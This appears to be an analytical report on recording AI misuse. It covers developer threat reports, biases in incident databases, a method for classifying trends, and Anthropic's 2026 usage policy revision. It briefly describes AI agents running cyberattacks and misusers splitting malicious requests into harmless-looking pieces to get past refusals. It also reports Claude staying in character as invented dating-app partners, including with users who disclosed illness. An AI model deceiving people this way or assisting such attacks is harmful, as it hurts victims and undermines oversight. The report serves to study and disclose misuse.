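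The score alone can't prove that autonomy is what makes an attacker dangerous, because one of its components is the model's contribution. An attack that an AI mostly ran would score highly almost by definition. Anthropic's later report is more careful to separate autonomy from harm. It says that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it covers.

That supports recording autonomy in a separate field, alongside the techniques. The September report already describes something like a scale. At the low end, a person asks Claude for help writing tools; further up, Claude carries out an attack while a person chooses each target; and at the top, it works for hours or days with hardly any supervision. Guru and colleagues similarly propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

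MITRE already partly addresses this in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of threats involving AI, which includes a technique called "Deploy AI Agent". Google applied it in May to a malicious Android program that repeatedly sent Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen and received instructions on what to press. The label shows that an attacker used an agent, but not how much of the operation the agent ran. Google mapped its cases to both ATLAS and ATT&CK, and a researcher who uses only ATT&CK would miss the agent.

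### Old methods or a new kind of attacker?

OpenAI's main finding in October 2025 was that people misusing AI were adding it to methods they already had. In its cyber cases, it found no new tactics and no sign that its models had given anyone abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so attackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them somewhere else.

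Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) came to a different conclusion the following month, reporting that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to using malicious software that can use AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026 Google described the first case in which it believes someone used AI to develop an attack program for a previously unknown software flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity rating. By September, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), Google had found a criminal group that used an AI coding tool to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

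In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the companies use different tests. OpenAI asked whether AI gave attackers anything new. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. An AI agent that does a team's work in an afternoon using only well-known methods provides no uplift by OpenAI's test but a great deal by Anthropic's. Anthropic agrees that the attackers it documented didn't need completely new techniques. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices.

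The second test is more relevant to the organisations under attack. Many small companies have been safe mainly because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time, and cheap automated attacks remove that protection.

The way models are misused has also changed since 2025, at least in cybercrime. In its October report, OpenAI wrote that one group of malware developers had not used its models to run any of their tools. A year later, Anthropic described models that ran commands on victims' systems. Google's evidence also supports this change, and it comes partly from Mandiant's investigations, so it doesn't depend only on what one developer noticed among its own customers.

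It is much less clear how common such attacks are. Only 6.5% of the 832 accounts, which go up to March 2026, used AI to move through a network. Google found in May that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. Even in Anthropic's most automated cases, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

Outside cybercrime, the 2025 finding has held up better. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* again found that misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. In several influence operations reported by Anthropic, people were already running the operation and used Claude somewhat like a sub-editor. Google had seen no breakthrough in influence operations by May.

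Surveillance may be changing faster. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts. The unit is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

None of the developers can measure uplift properly, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. But developers have better evidence than journalists, since they can read what the model contributed. Anthropic, for example, judged that Claude's help to one virus researcher had been mainly clerical, though this is an estimate by the company that sells the model.

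### Why companies publish, and how they choose

Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It also hopes to help other developers recognise the same patterns and to show governments and civil society how new threats develop. OpenAI gives similar reasons but connects them to its aim of building "democratic AI" and resisting authoritarian governments. Google says it shares its findings with the wider security and AI community. These disclosures have practical benefits, as the tip about Kenya shows.

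Companies that want to warn others will choose the most instructive cases. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. An unskilled fraudster who asks for a phishing email and is refused is unlikely to appear. The 832 accounts are a much larger group, but they were also selected, and heavy users leave more detail than people who try something once. Neither collection can show what share of misuse is autonomous, state-sponsored or successful.

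The totals also depend on where and how hard a company looks. Anthropic added conventional weapons to the areas it covers after its November 2025 report. Weapons developers may have started using Claude, or Anthropic may have started looking for them, and probably both. Its investigators once searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search gives a better idea of how common misuse is than selected cases do, however many there are, but threat reports rarely include one.

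Strict safeguards can also make a company's record look better by sending misuse elsewhere. The banned platform for life scientists was later set up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. A developer that saw fewer such requests afterwards could easily think it had solved the problem.

The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) carries the heading "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promotes a Google product that defends against such attacks. In a long section on distillation, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models. OpenAI's June report covers campaigns against American data centres, which its business needs, and a related network that spread false claims about OpenAI. The company gives these campaigns a whole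 report although, by its own assessment, they had almost no audience.

None of this makes the findings false, and a company has commercial reasons to play down misuse as well. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but it doesn't explain how it reached this flattering figure. The most believable passages are perhaps those that embarrass the company. Anthropic admits that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the dating-app exchanges it sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. It also says that one Chinese surveillance operation used Claude across many sessions without the safeguards intervening.

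Outsiders can check only parts of a threat report. The conversations are private, and Anthropic anonymised the data on the 832 accounts, so outsiders cannot recode them as they could Li and colleagues' 499 incidents. Companies do publish technical traces, such as web addresses, which other investigators can look for on their own systems. Developers, in turn, usually cannot follow an operation once the material leaves their service. OpenAI says it could not verify what the attackers in its malware cases did elsewhere.

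Developers' records sometimes match outside reports. Anthropic's description of a commercial surveillance platform closely matches one that journalists at Forbidden Stories had found in a leaked brochure in 2023. Anthropic also describes Russian spies who stole data through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had reported in July 2026. Such matches are good evidence that an operation existed, but they can't confirm what Claude contributed, because only Anthropic has those records.

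## Which misuse goes unrecorded, and what can the counts show?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints about online crime that the bureau received in 2025 and classed as AI-related. AIID has about 400 entries for the same year, covering every kind of AI harm worldwide. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because one entry can stand for thousands of victims. Still, most of the people who complained to the FBI will never appear in a public database, and the FBI's count leaves out victims who don't complain.

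### Six filters

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters, all of which a harm has to pass. The table uses invented probabilities to compare a fake video of a film star selling an investment with a small scam in a language that database editors seldom read. Each figure is the chance that a case passes a filter, given that it has passed all those above it.

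| Filter | What has to happen | Film star | Small scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI played a part | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.8 | 0.1 |
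| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| All six, multiplied | | 0.56 | 0.00054 |

The fake video of a film star has a better than even chance of entering the database, while the scam has about one chance in 1,850. The video is therefore roughly a thousand times as likely to appear, although no single filter makes it more than nine times as likely to get through. If there were 100 such videos and 100,000 such scams, the database would hold about 56 of the videos and 54 of the scams, and a reader would think the two were equally common.

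A small change in one filter can also make misuse appear to rise sharply. If an editor starts reading the local press and the chance of capture for the scams rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the same 100,000 scams produce 432 entries instead of 54, with no additional victims. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when AIID's editor began to follow the news in Kosovo.

Mengesha and colleagues define attribution as recognising the harm as an AI failure, a definition that suits accidents better than misuse. After a car crash, the car's maker is known and investigators can ask questions. A fraudster wants to hide that a machine was speaking, so misuse probably goes unrecognised at this step more often than malfunctions do.

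### Which cases get through

Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to overrepresent sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced, English-speaking people and underrepresent slow or scattered harms to people journalists rarely meet. The evidence for this is good on some points and limited on others.

Press attention is uneven. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents and found between one and 58 reports for each. The number of incidents with no reports is unknown. Newer collections have similar problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, got its largest block of cases from one independent research site, and warns that its counts depend on who publishes. It also notes that people seldom report safeguards that worked. Readers will therefore tend to overestimate how often safeguards fail.

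The bias towards English is the easiest to document. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined AIID and the AIAAIC repository as of May 2024. The websites that had supplied the most reports to AIID were all American or British, led by the Guardian. Seven names accounted for 70% of AIID's incidents, though one of these was "Anonymous", which may cover many people. In AIAAIC, 424 of the 905 incidents concerned the United States and only 21 concerned India, which has about four times as many people. Some of that gap must reflect a real difference, since American companies deploy a lot of AI, but probably not all of it does.

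The same slant affects studies that use these databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and warns against reading its figures as global because all three rely mostly on English-language reporting. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Translation alone wouldn't solve the problem, because news coverage also differs by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of articles on each kind of AI risk varied among the six countries it compared.

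The evidence that well-resourced victims are more likely to get an entry is less direct. In the 48 incidents where someone responsible had publicly responded, Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations get fuller responses than individuals, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. These responses came after the harm, but an investigation also produces documents that a journalist can use.

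All of the 1,331 child incidents came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none includes a child's own account. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate pictures, but it says shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help. Large companies, even with the best lawyers, may have the strongest reasons to say nothing. Some organisations hit by ransomware report the attack to the FBI but not their losses, which makes the total for losses artificially low.

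Databases of events seldom record slow harms, as Li and colleagues observed, but misuse can also happen too fast to count. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. At that rate, it would produce about 160,000 images in a day, which a database of events might well record as a single entry.

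Concealed use of AI is probably the most important gap in records of misuse. Only 2.2% of the complaints to the FBI in 2025 carried its AI label, while 12% of the scams in the Gallup survey involved AI or a deepfake. The comparison is rough, because the FBI's million complaints include data breaches and threats as well as scams. But the FBI also said its AI figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can also make the opposite mistake and take a skilled human impersonator for AI.

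Even when everyone agrees that AI was involved, the tool is often unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 had no identified developer. AIID's editor Daniel Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Meta but seldom find out what software made the fake. Developers who want to learn from such a case can't tell whether their software was used.

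Some errors make the count too high. The OECD's software groups articles about an event within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story a month later as a separate incident. The monitor also counts some trend stories as events, as it did with the year of cryptocurrency fraud. Mengesha and colleagues still think a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

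### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, according to Booth. Three different things can produce such a rise:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that a tool has a million uses in one year and causes 1,000 harms, of which the press reports 10%. That gives 100 reports. The next year there are three million uses and 200 reports. Reports have doubled, but what happened to the danger of each use depends on the share of harms that the press reported in the second year:

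| Share reported in year two | Harms in year two | Harms per 1,000 uses | Change from year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.33 | Down by two-thirds |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.67 | Down by a third |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1.33 | Up by a third |

If journalists kept reporting 10% of cases, the risk per use fell even though the number of victims doubled. A developer could truthfully call that progress, while a victims' charity would have twice as much work. If journalists had lost interest and reported only 5%, both the developer and the charity would have reason to worry.

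The share of incidents reported changes over time, and not always in the same direction. Atherton told Booth that the rise in AI incidents partly reflects closer media attention. But in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suspect that underreporting is growing as AI becomes routine and single incidents stop being news.

Trout and colleagues compared incidents with use by building an index of each. The incident index drew on AIID entries, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for moderation, banned accounts and reported content. The use index drew on numbers of users and messages, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose almost fourfold and use rose about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

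The direction of this result is fairly robust. When Trout and colleagues left out one or two of the data series at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The size of the fall varies widely. AIID entries divided by business spending fell by 91% over the two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions divided by messages to ChatGPT fell by only 12.5% in the one year with data. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual figures can't formally establish a trend.

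The ratio is even harder to interpret for misuse, because the index also counts malfunctions and a banned account may represent harm that the company prevented. If another hundred million people start asking chatbots for recipes while fraudsters carry on as before, misuse per message will fall, but nobody will be safer from fraud. The better denominator for fraud is usually the number of people the fraudsters approached.

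### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method, called SORT, that requires analysts to state which denominator they have chosen. The analyst first asks how many *risk events* occur in a given *timeframe* for a given *subject* with a given *opportunity* to suffer harm. The subject might be adults in one country, the opportunity a fraudulent phone call, the risk event a loss of money and the timeframe a year. Doctors use a similar formula to frame questions about treatments.

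The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, with the best evidence available:

1. An authoritative count, such as compulsory crash reports, which deserves high confidence.
2. An estimate from related data, such as a survey combined with a census, which deserves medium confidence.
3. The judgement of a panel of experts, which deserves low confidence.
4. No estimate at all.

Recorded incidents provide a lower limit on harm, and a broader category can provide an upper one, since cloned-voice fraud can't have more victims than fraud as a whole. Exposure has no ready-made lower limit. The analyst must abstain if the highest plausible figure is more than a hundred times the lowest. The automated search for incidents also ends in abstention if it finds fewer than three clear matches in either period.

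If both trends are clear enough, the question falls into one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep watching | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue what works | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

The names can mislead. "Mitigating" sounds reassuring, but it also describes the middle row of the earlier example, in which the number of victims doubled.

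The method works well for self-driving cars in the United States, where companies must report certain crashes. Reports rose from 526 in 2024 to 975 in 2025. The first version of the paper estimated that the distance driven had doubled, and a later version estimated that it had grown 3.3-fold. The answer was "mitigating" in both versions, because the method gives only the direction of change and distance grew faster than reports under either estimate.

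The approach worked less well for a case about chatbots and self-harm. The researchers asked how many Americans who use chatbots for emotional support receive replies that encourage suicidal thoughts or fail to discourage them. In the first version of the paper, eight matching entries from the OECD's monitor for 2024 represented 9 to 17 people, while the 55 entries for 2025 represented 100,000 to a million. A later version has only 12 matches for 2025, representing 10,014 to 110,025 people. Two composite entries, each covering many people, accounted for most of that total. This is not a misuse case, because nobody deliberately used the chatbot to do harm, but a few composite entries can dominate the total in any catalogue.

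The result depends on how a language model read a couple of articles, so it would be unwise to call this a sharp rise in harm. On the chatbot question, the model agreed with human raters about whether an entry was a match (average kappa 0.81), but the published scores don't cover the number of victims. Anyone who adds up victims from news reports should show the total with and without its largest entries.

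### Trying the method on cloned voices

The fake kidnapping call in Martinez raises the question of how many adults in the United States lose money in a calendar year after receiving a call in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to imitate someone they know.

There is a little official evidence about harm. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that "distress scams", in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, cost the people who complained more than $5 million in 2025. If the typical victim lost $5,400, as the mother in Martinez did, the total would represent about 900 people.

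An upper limit has to come from broader data. Gallup's estimates of 15 million scam victims and a 12% share for AI would give about 1.8 million people if each victim suffered one scam. That figure covers every use of AI in scams, including fake adverts and written messages. It is about 2,000 times the lower estimate, far beyond the hundredfold limit, so under this method no estimate should be given. A survey specifically about cloned voices might narrow the range enough to allow one.

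Correcting for victims who don't report fraud doesn't help much. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that only 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Dividing 900 by 0.048 gives about 19,000 people. But the surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, before anyone could clone a relative's voice from a short clip.

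The Consumer Federation of America uses a smaller correction. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimate that true losses in 2025 were just over seven times what people reported to the FBI. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied a general multiplier, and the estimate adds no new evidence about AI. A multiplier of seven for dollars lost could be compatible with one of about 20 for the number of victims if those who lose the most are the most likely to complain.

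The trend is also hard to establish, because 2025 was the first year the FBI counted AI-related crime separately. The 2026 figure will help, but complaints could rise just because more victims may have learned to suspect a cloned voice.

There are no data on exposure, because nobody counts the scam calls. An analyst could use the number of adults with a telephone instead, but that number hardly changes from year to year, so any rise in victims would produce the label "escalating". Scammers making ten times as many calls and deceiving twice as many people would produce the same label, even though people had become much better at resisting the scam.

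In the paper's discussion section, the researchers call deepfake investment scams and voice-clone fraud escalating, on the grounds that exposure was almost flat while harm rose sharply. In an appendix to the later version, they define exposure to investment scams as the number of attempts and decline to classify the scams, though they add that "mitigating" seems more likely than not. The scams were the same, but the researchers had changed what they meant by exposure. Declining to classify them is better, because a label that depends so heavily on an unmeasured quantity is of very little use to a government.

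Mengesha and colleagues also offer a way to calculate how much weight a guess deserves. The analyst estimates harm and exposure for each year, and the factor by which each estimate could be wrong. A computer then draws thousands of possible values. Suppose an analyst guesses that victims of cloned voices rose by half and calls doubled. Each year's number of victims could be wrong by a factor of two, and each year's number of calls by a factor of three. Calls then rise in about 81% of the draws and fall in 19%, a difference of 62 percentage points. Victims per call fall in about 62% and rise in 38%, a difference of 24 points. The method multiplies the two differences (0.62 × 0.24) and assigns the result, about 15% of the weight, to the four trajectories. The other 85% goes to "unclassifiable".

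The researchers acknowledge that officials could use the label "unclassifiable", even when it is honest, as an excuse to do nothing. It would be more sensible to use it to identify what to measure. Telephone companies and banks could probably supply much of the missing information about cloned voices.

### What biased records can still establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse happens. The fraud against Arup, for example, showed that fake video meetings are a real danger, but it can't be used to estimate how many other companies have had such a meeting.

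Records can also show how a misuse works. According to Richards and colleagues, critics of AIID complain that news reports contain too little technical detail for engineers to learn from. That matters less for fraud, where the useful details are often whom the scammer impersonated, what story they told and how the money left the account. Journalists and courts record these details well. But the records overrepresent methods that somebody noticed, so they are a better guide to clumsy misusers than to careful ones.

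A count of incidents can provide a lower limit on confirmed harm, but only after a researcher has removed duplicates, checked the evidence that AI was involved and excluded failed attempts. AIID's raw total isn't such a limit, because AIID accepts allegations and near misses. People reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI. That figure is a minimum for losses to AI-assisted crime only if the complainants were right that AI was involved, and it doesn't show that they would have kept their money if the criminals hadn't used AI.

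A database that misses most cases can still show a trend accurately if the share it records stays constant. If it records 1% of a certain fraud every year, a doubling of entries means a doubling of fraud. This is the main reason Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals. They admit that the assumption of a constant share often fails, because a viral story or a new reporting law can change the share suddenly. A researcher who relies on it should at least check whether the editors changed their methods or the press took up the subject.

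Comparisons between kinds of misuse are much less reliable, because each kind passes through the filters at a different rate. The invented film star and the small scam had almost equal numbers of entries, although one was a thousand times as common as the other. A ranking by number of entries therefore partly reflects how easily journalists find each kind of misuse.

Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases a record leaves out. Suppose one list has 100 cases, a second has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40% of the cases on the first, so it probably includes about 40% of all cases, which makes the true total about 200. The two lists together contain 140 different cases, so about 60 are missing from both.

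The calculation assumes that the lists were compiled independently. AIID and the OECD's monitor both depend on news reports, and their sources probably overlap a great deal. If 60 cases appeared on both lists because both had used the same newspapers, the estimated total would fall to 133, and only 13 would seem to be missing. Comparing a news database with complaints to the police or a bank's private records would be more informative, if someone could match the cases without exposing the victims.

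An empty category shows less than any other count, because editors cannot find a misuse that no victim detects, and analysts will not write a monitoring question about a harm that nobody has imagined. To find those cases, researchers need developers' private logs, deliberate searches like the one in Kosovo, or workshops of the kind Brundage and colleagues held before there were any cases to count.

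## How do developers turn recorded misuse into usage rules?

People who open a Claude account agree to Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits using Claude for fake reviews, weapons design and many other purposes. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains that developers make such rules binding by putting them in their terms of service or in a model's licence. A model card, which describes what a model is meant for, isn't an enforceable contract.

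Developers set usage policies for users and separate rules for how their models behave. The two overlap because a developer can train its model to refuse requests that the usage policy prohibits. Developers also train models to be polite, though no usage policy in Klyman's account requires users to request polite text.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the customers of other companies that build on Claude. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a business that reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service has the same obligations as a direct customer. Anyone who builds or runs an AI agent must also make sure its actions follow the rules, even when the agent acts on its own. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of violations, such as an agent that tracks people's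 online activity without their knowledge or consent.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. He read them line by line and listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited, then checked each policy against the full list.

| Prohibited use | Policies that named it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
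| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

Klyman counted a prohibition only if a policy used nearly the same words as his category, so the low figures for weapons and surveillance don't mean that the other 23 developers allowed both. A general ban on illegal activity, for example, would cover many weapons without naming them. The table better shows which uses developers thought worth naming. Few named surveillance in 2024, but two years later it was one of the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's threat report.

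The large developers also organised their rules differently. Google and OpenAI each had a standalone policy for all their models. Meta put its rules in the licence of Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. Those rules correspond to three groups of risk in Meta's technical report: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice. Anthropic named 69 prohibited uses, the most of any developer that kept its models closed, while OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each. Reka, a smaller company, named 15. A longer list gives users more notice of what is prohibited, but it isn't necessarily stricter, since a one-sentence ban on "illegal activity" can forbid more uses than a page of examples does.

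Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and that they alone decided what counted as acceptable. Some developers used the rules to keep out competitors or whole industries. Threat reports have since described some enforcement, but they seldom show how often a company applies a particular rule.

### Anthropic's revision of 2026

Anthropic's policy is a good test of whether recorded misuse changes the rules, because the company has published several versions and says what led to the latest one. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) gave general reasons, such as the practical uses of the company's models, new laws, and the growing ability of its models and of its tools for detecting "potential misuse". A year later the company could cite recorded cases, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) connected more detailed rules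 on cyberattacks to one of its threat reports.

The current version of Anthropic's Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most changes clarify existing rules, and the revision draws on patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance that the company had described in September. The table lists the main changes, including several unrelated to those patterns.

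| Subject | Main change | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive campaigns | One section for fake accounts, news outlets and reviews | Clearer, and wider in places | Recorded misuse |
| Weapons | Names software, components, testing and armed drones | Clearer, and wider in places | Recorded misuse |
| Surveillance | Names stored data and the building of tools | Clearer, and wider in places | Recorded misuse |
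| Elections | Drops the ban on personalised targeting of voters | Looser | A gradual retreat from broad political bans |
| Automated publishing | Drops compulsory human review and AI labels | Looser | A rewritten list of high-risk uses |
| Machines that could injure people | Requires someone who can stop them | Stricter | New abilities of the models |
| Treatment of the models | Bans sustained, needless cruelty | Stricter | Possible moral status of AI |

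Anthropic stopped all the operations in its September report under the old policy, so it evidently didn't need new wording to ban anyone. The new wording matters more to honest customers. Cornelißen observes that a client or a company's own lawyers can now cite an explicit rule against a product team, which could previously have argued about what a general rule meant.

### Deceptive campaigns

Anthropic had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Its rules already prohibited this, but they were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A new section brings these rules together and applies whether the aim is political or commercial.

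Several of Anthropic's clauses read like descriptions of recorded cases. One prohibits distributing content through seemingly independent outlets to hide its common source, as the 70 news sites connected to a French advertising agency did. Another covers bots that claim to be human, like the invented partners on the dating apps. Anthropic also forbids users to build the tools for such campaigns or sell them as a service, so a contractor that supplies them breaks the rules even if somebody else posts the messages.

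Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, highlights a ban on manipulating the sources from which search engines and AI systems take their answers. A company may not, for example, set up several sites that pose as unrelated and all praise its product. This misuse barely features in the taxonomies based on news reports, perhaps because the people it misleads see only a confident answer from a chatbot and have no reason to complain.

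Anthropic's changes to its impersonation rules also help with borderline cases. The previous version prohibited impersonation that misled people about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". Anthropic has removed that phrase and added an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, so a satirical face swap is acceptable if the audience knows what it is. A candidate's authorised speech dubbed into another language is harder to classify. The speech does come from the candidate, but the election rules require disclosure of synthetic media, so a campaign would be wise to label it.

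### Weapons

The earlier clause, which ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* preserves, forbade users to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" weapons and other systems designed to harm or kill people. It also prohibited work on ways of delivering weapons. The new clause adds testing to the prohibited activities and explicitly covers software and components for operating weapons, including those that choose a weapon's target or control when it fires. It also prohibits arming drones and other vehicles.

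Anthropic says it found several attempts to use Claude for weapons guidance or control software, according to *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) also lists weapons software among the September cases. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

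These cases show why the choice of verbs matters. Someone who writes targeting software for an existing missile hasn't produced or acquired a weapon, and could claim not to have designed one. The earlier wording about delivery might have covered this work, but a reviewer would have had to argue that it did. The rule also used to describe the forbidden systems as those meant to harm people. It now describes them as those that deliver "lethal or destructive force", which would include a drone built to wreck an empty power station.

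Some of this restores earlier wording. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already barred customers from using Claude to "utilize" weapons, a word missing from the clause that ConductAtlas recorded in March 2026. Anthropic seems to have learned from the record of misuse that a word it had dropped was useful.

### Surveillance

Anthropic previously prohibited users from tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. The new rules cover location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications and associations. Emotion recognition now has its own clause, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

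Two additions closely fit the September cases. The first applies the ban to the analysis of data already collected as well as to live tracking, which clearly covers the Chinese office that produced thousands of investigations with an AI assistant. The second forbids users to build or improve tools for the surveillance that the section prohibits. It plainly covers the consultant who built a system for Mali's intelligence service, even if he never followed anyone himself.

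Without exceptions, a clause this broad would prohibit a lot of harmless work, so Anthropic permits analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. It also permits anonymised statistics, content moderation, authorised security research and journalism. None of these exceptions applies if the work is used for a forbidden purpose. Cornelißen advises companies that analyse individual employees' messages to make sure they have proper consent or another legal basis, though consent is the safer of the two under the policy's wording.

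Anthropic's surveillance rule also differs from OpenAI's in requiring consent rather than authorization. In September 2025, OpenAI's policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which, as Gizmodo noted, might not rule out legal monitoring. Police officers with a warrant have the authority to read a suspect's messages but don't have the suspect's consent, so a request to help them would break Anthropic's rule, though OpenAI's wording might have allowed it.

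American agencies, including the FBI and the immigration service, had already found Anthropic's rules frustrating, but the company hasn't relaxed them. Its new text prohibits both making and suggesting decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute, whereas the old text referred to making "determinations". The new text allows police and courts to use Claude for legal research.

Anthropic's 2026 rules may prohibit searches for missing people. In 2023 the company explicitly let American police analyse data to find them. The 2026 text contains no such exception, and a missing person can't consent to being found. Anthropic probably wouldn't ban a rescue team over this, but the team would have to rely on the company's discretion.

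### Elections

Anthropic's rules on politics have loosened. In 2023 the company banned businesses from using its models for political campaigning, advocacy or lobbying. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) still prohibited advocacy and lobbying. It narrowed the ban in 2025 after users complained, but continued to forbid "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo reports that Anthropic has since removed that rule too.

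A campaign may therefore use Claude to write one honest message for a retired nurse and another for a young farmer. It may not lie to either of them about a candidate or the voting procedure, impersonate an election official, or send large numbers of automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. Anthropic has moved from prohibiting a kind of campaigning to prohibiting deception and disruption. This is easier to defend because parties sent different leaflets to different voters long before AI.

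The documented cases don't show whether this was safe. Targeting and personalisation accounted for only five of the 249 tags in the study by Marchal and colleagues, so there was little evidence of widespread abuse. But personalised messages are unusually hard to catch, because each recipient sees only one and nobody outside the campaign can compare them.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules.

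The 0.002% figure represents about five conversations if the whole sample was American, and fewer if it wasn't. With a true average of five, chance alone would often produce a count of three or eight, so the figure can't support any claim about a trend. It also covers only the consumer app, and people running a professional campaign might well connect their own software to Claude instead. Any single conversation with the person who requested posts about Kenya in batches of 50 could have looked ordinary.

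### Rules with another origin

The ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Anthropic's models got most of the headlines, though Cornelißen rightly calls it the least important change for companies that build products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects the ban to the company's work on whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The ban doesn't apply to ordinary complaints, dark fiction or research, and Anthropic will enforce it mainly by ending conversations. It doesn't come from a record of harm to people, and none of the misuse taxonomies would cover a breach of it, since the only possible victim is the model.

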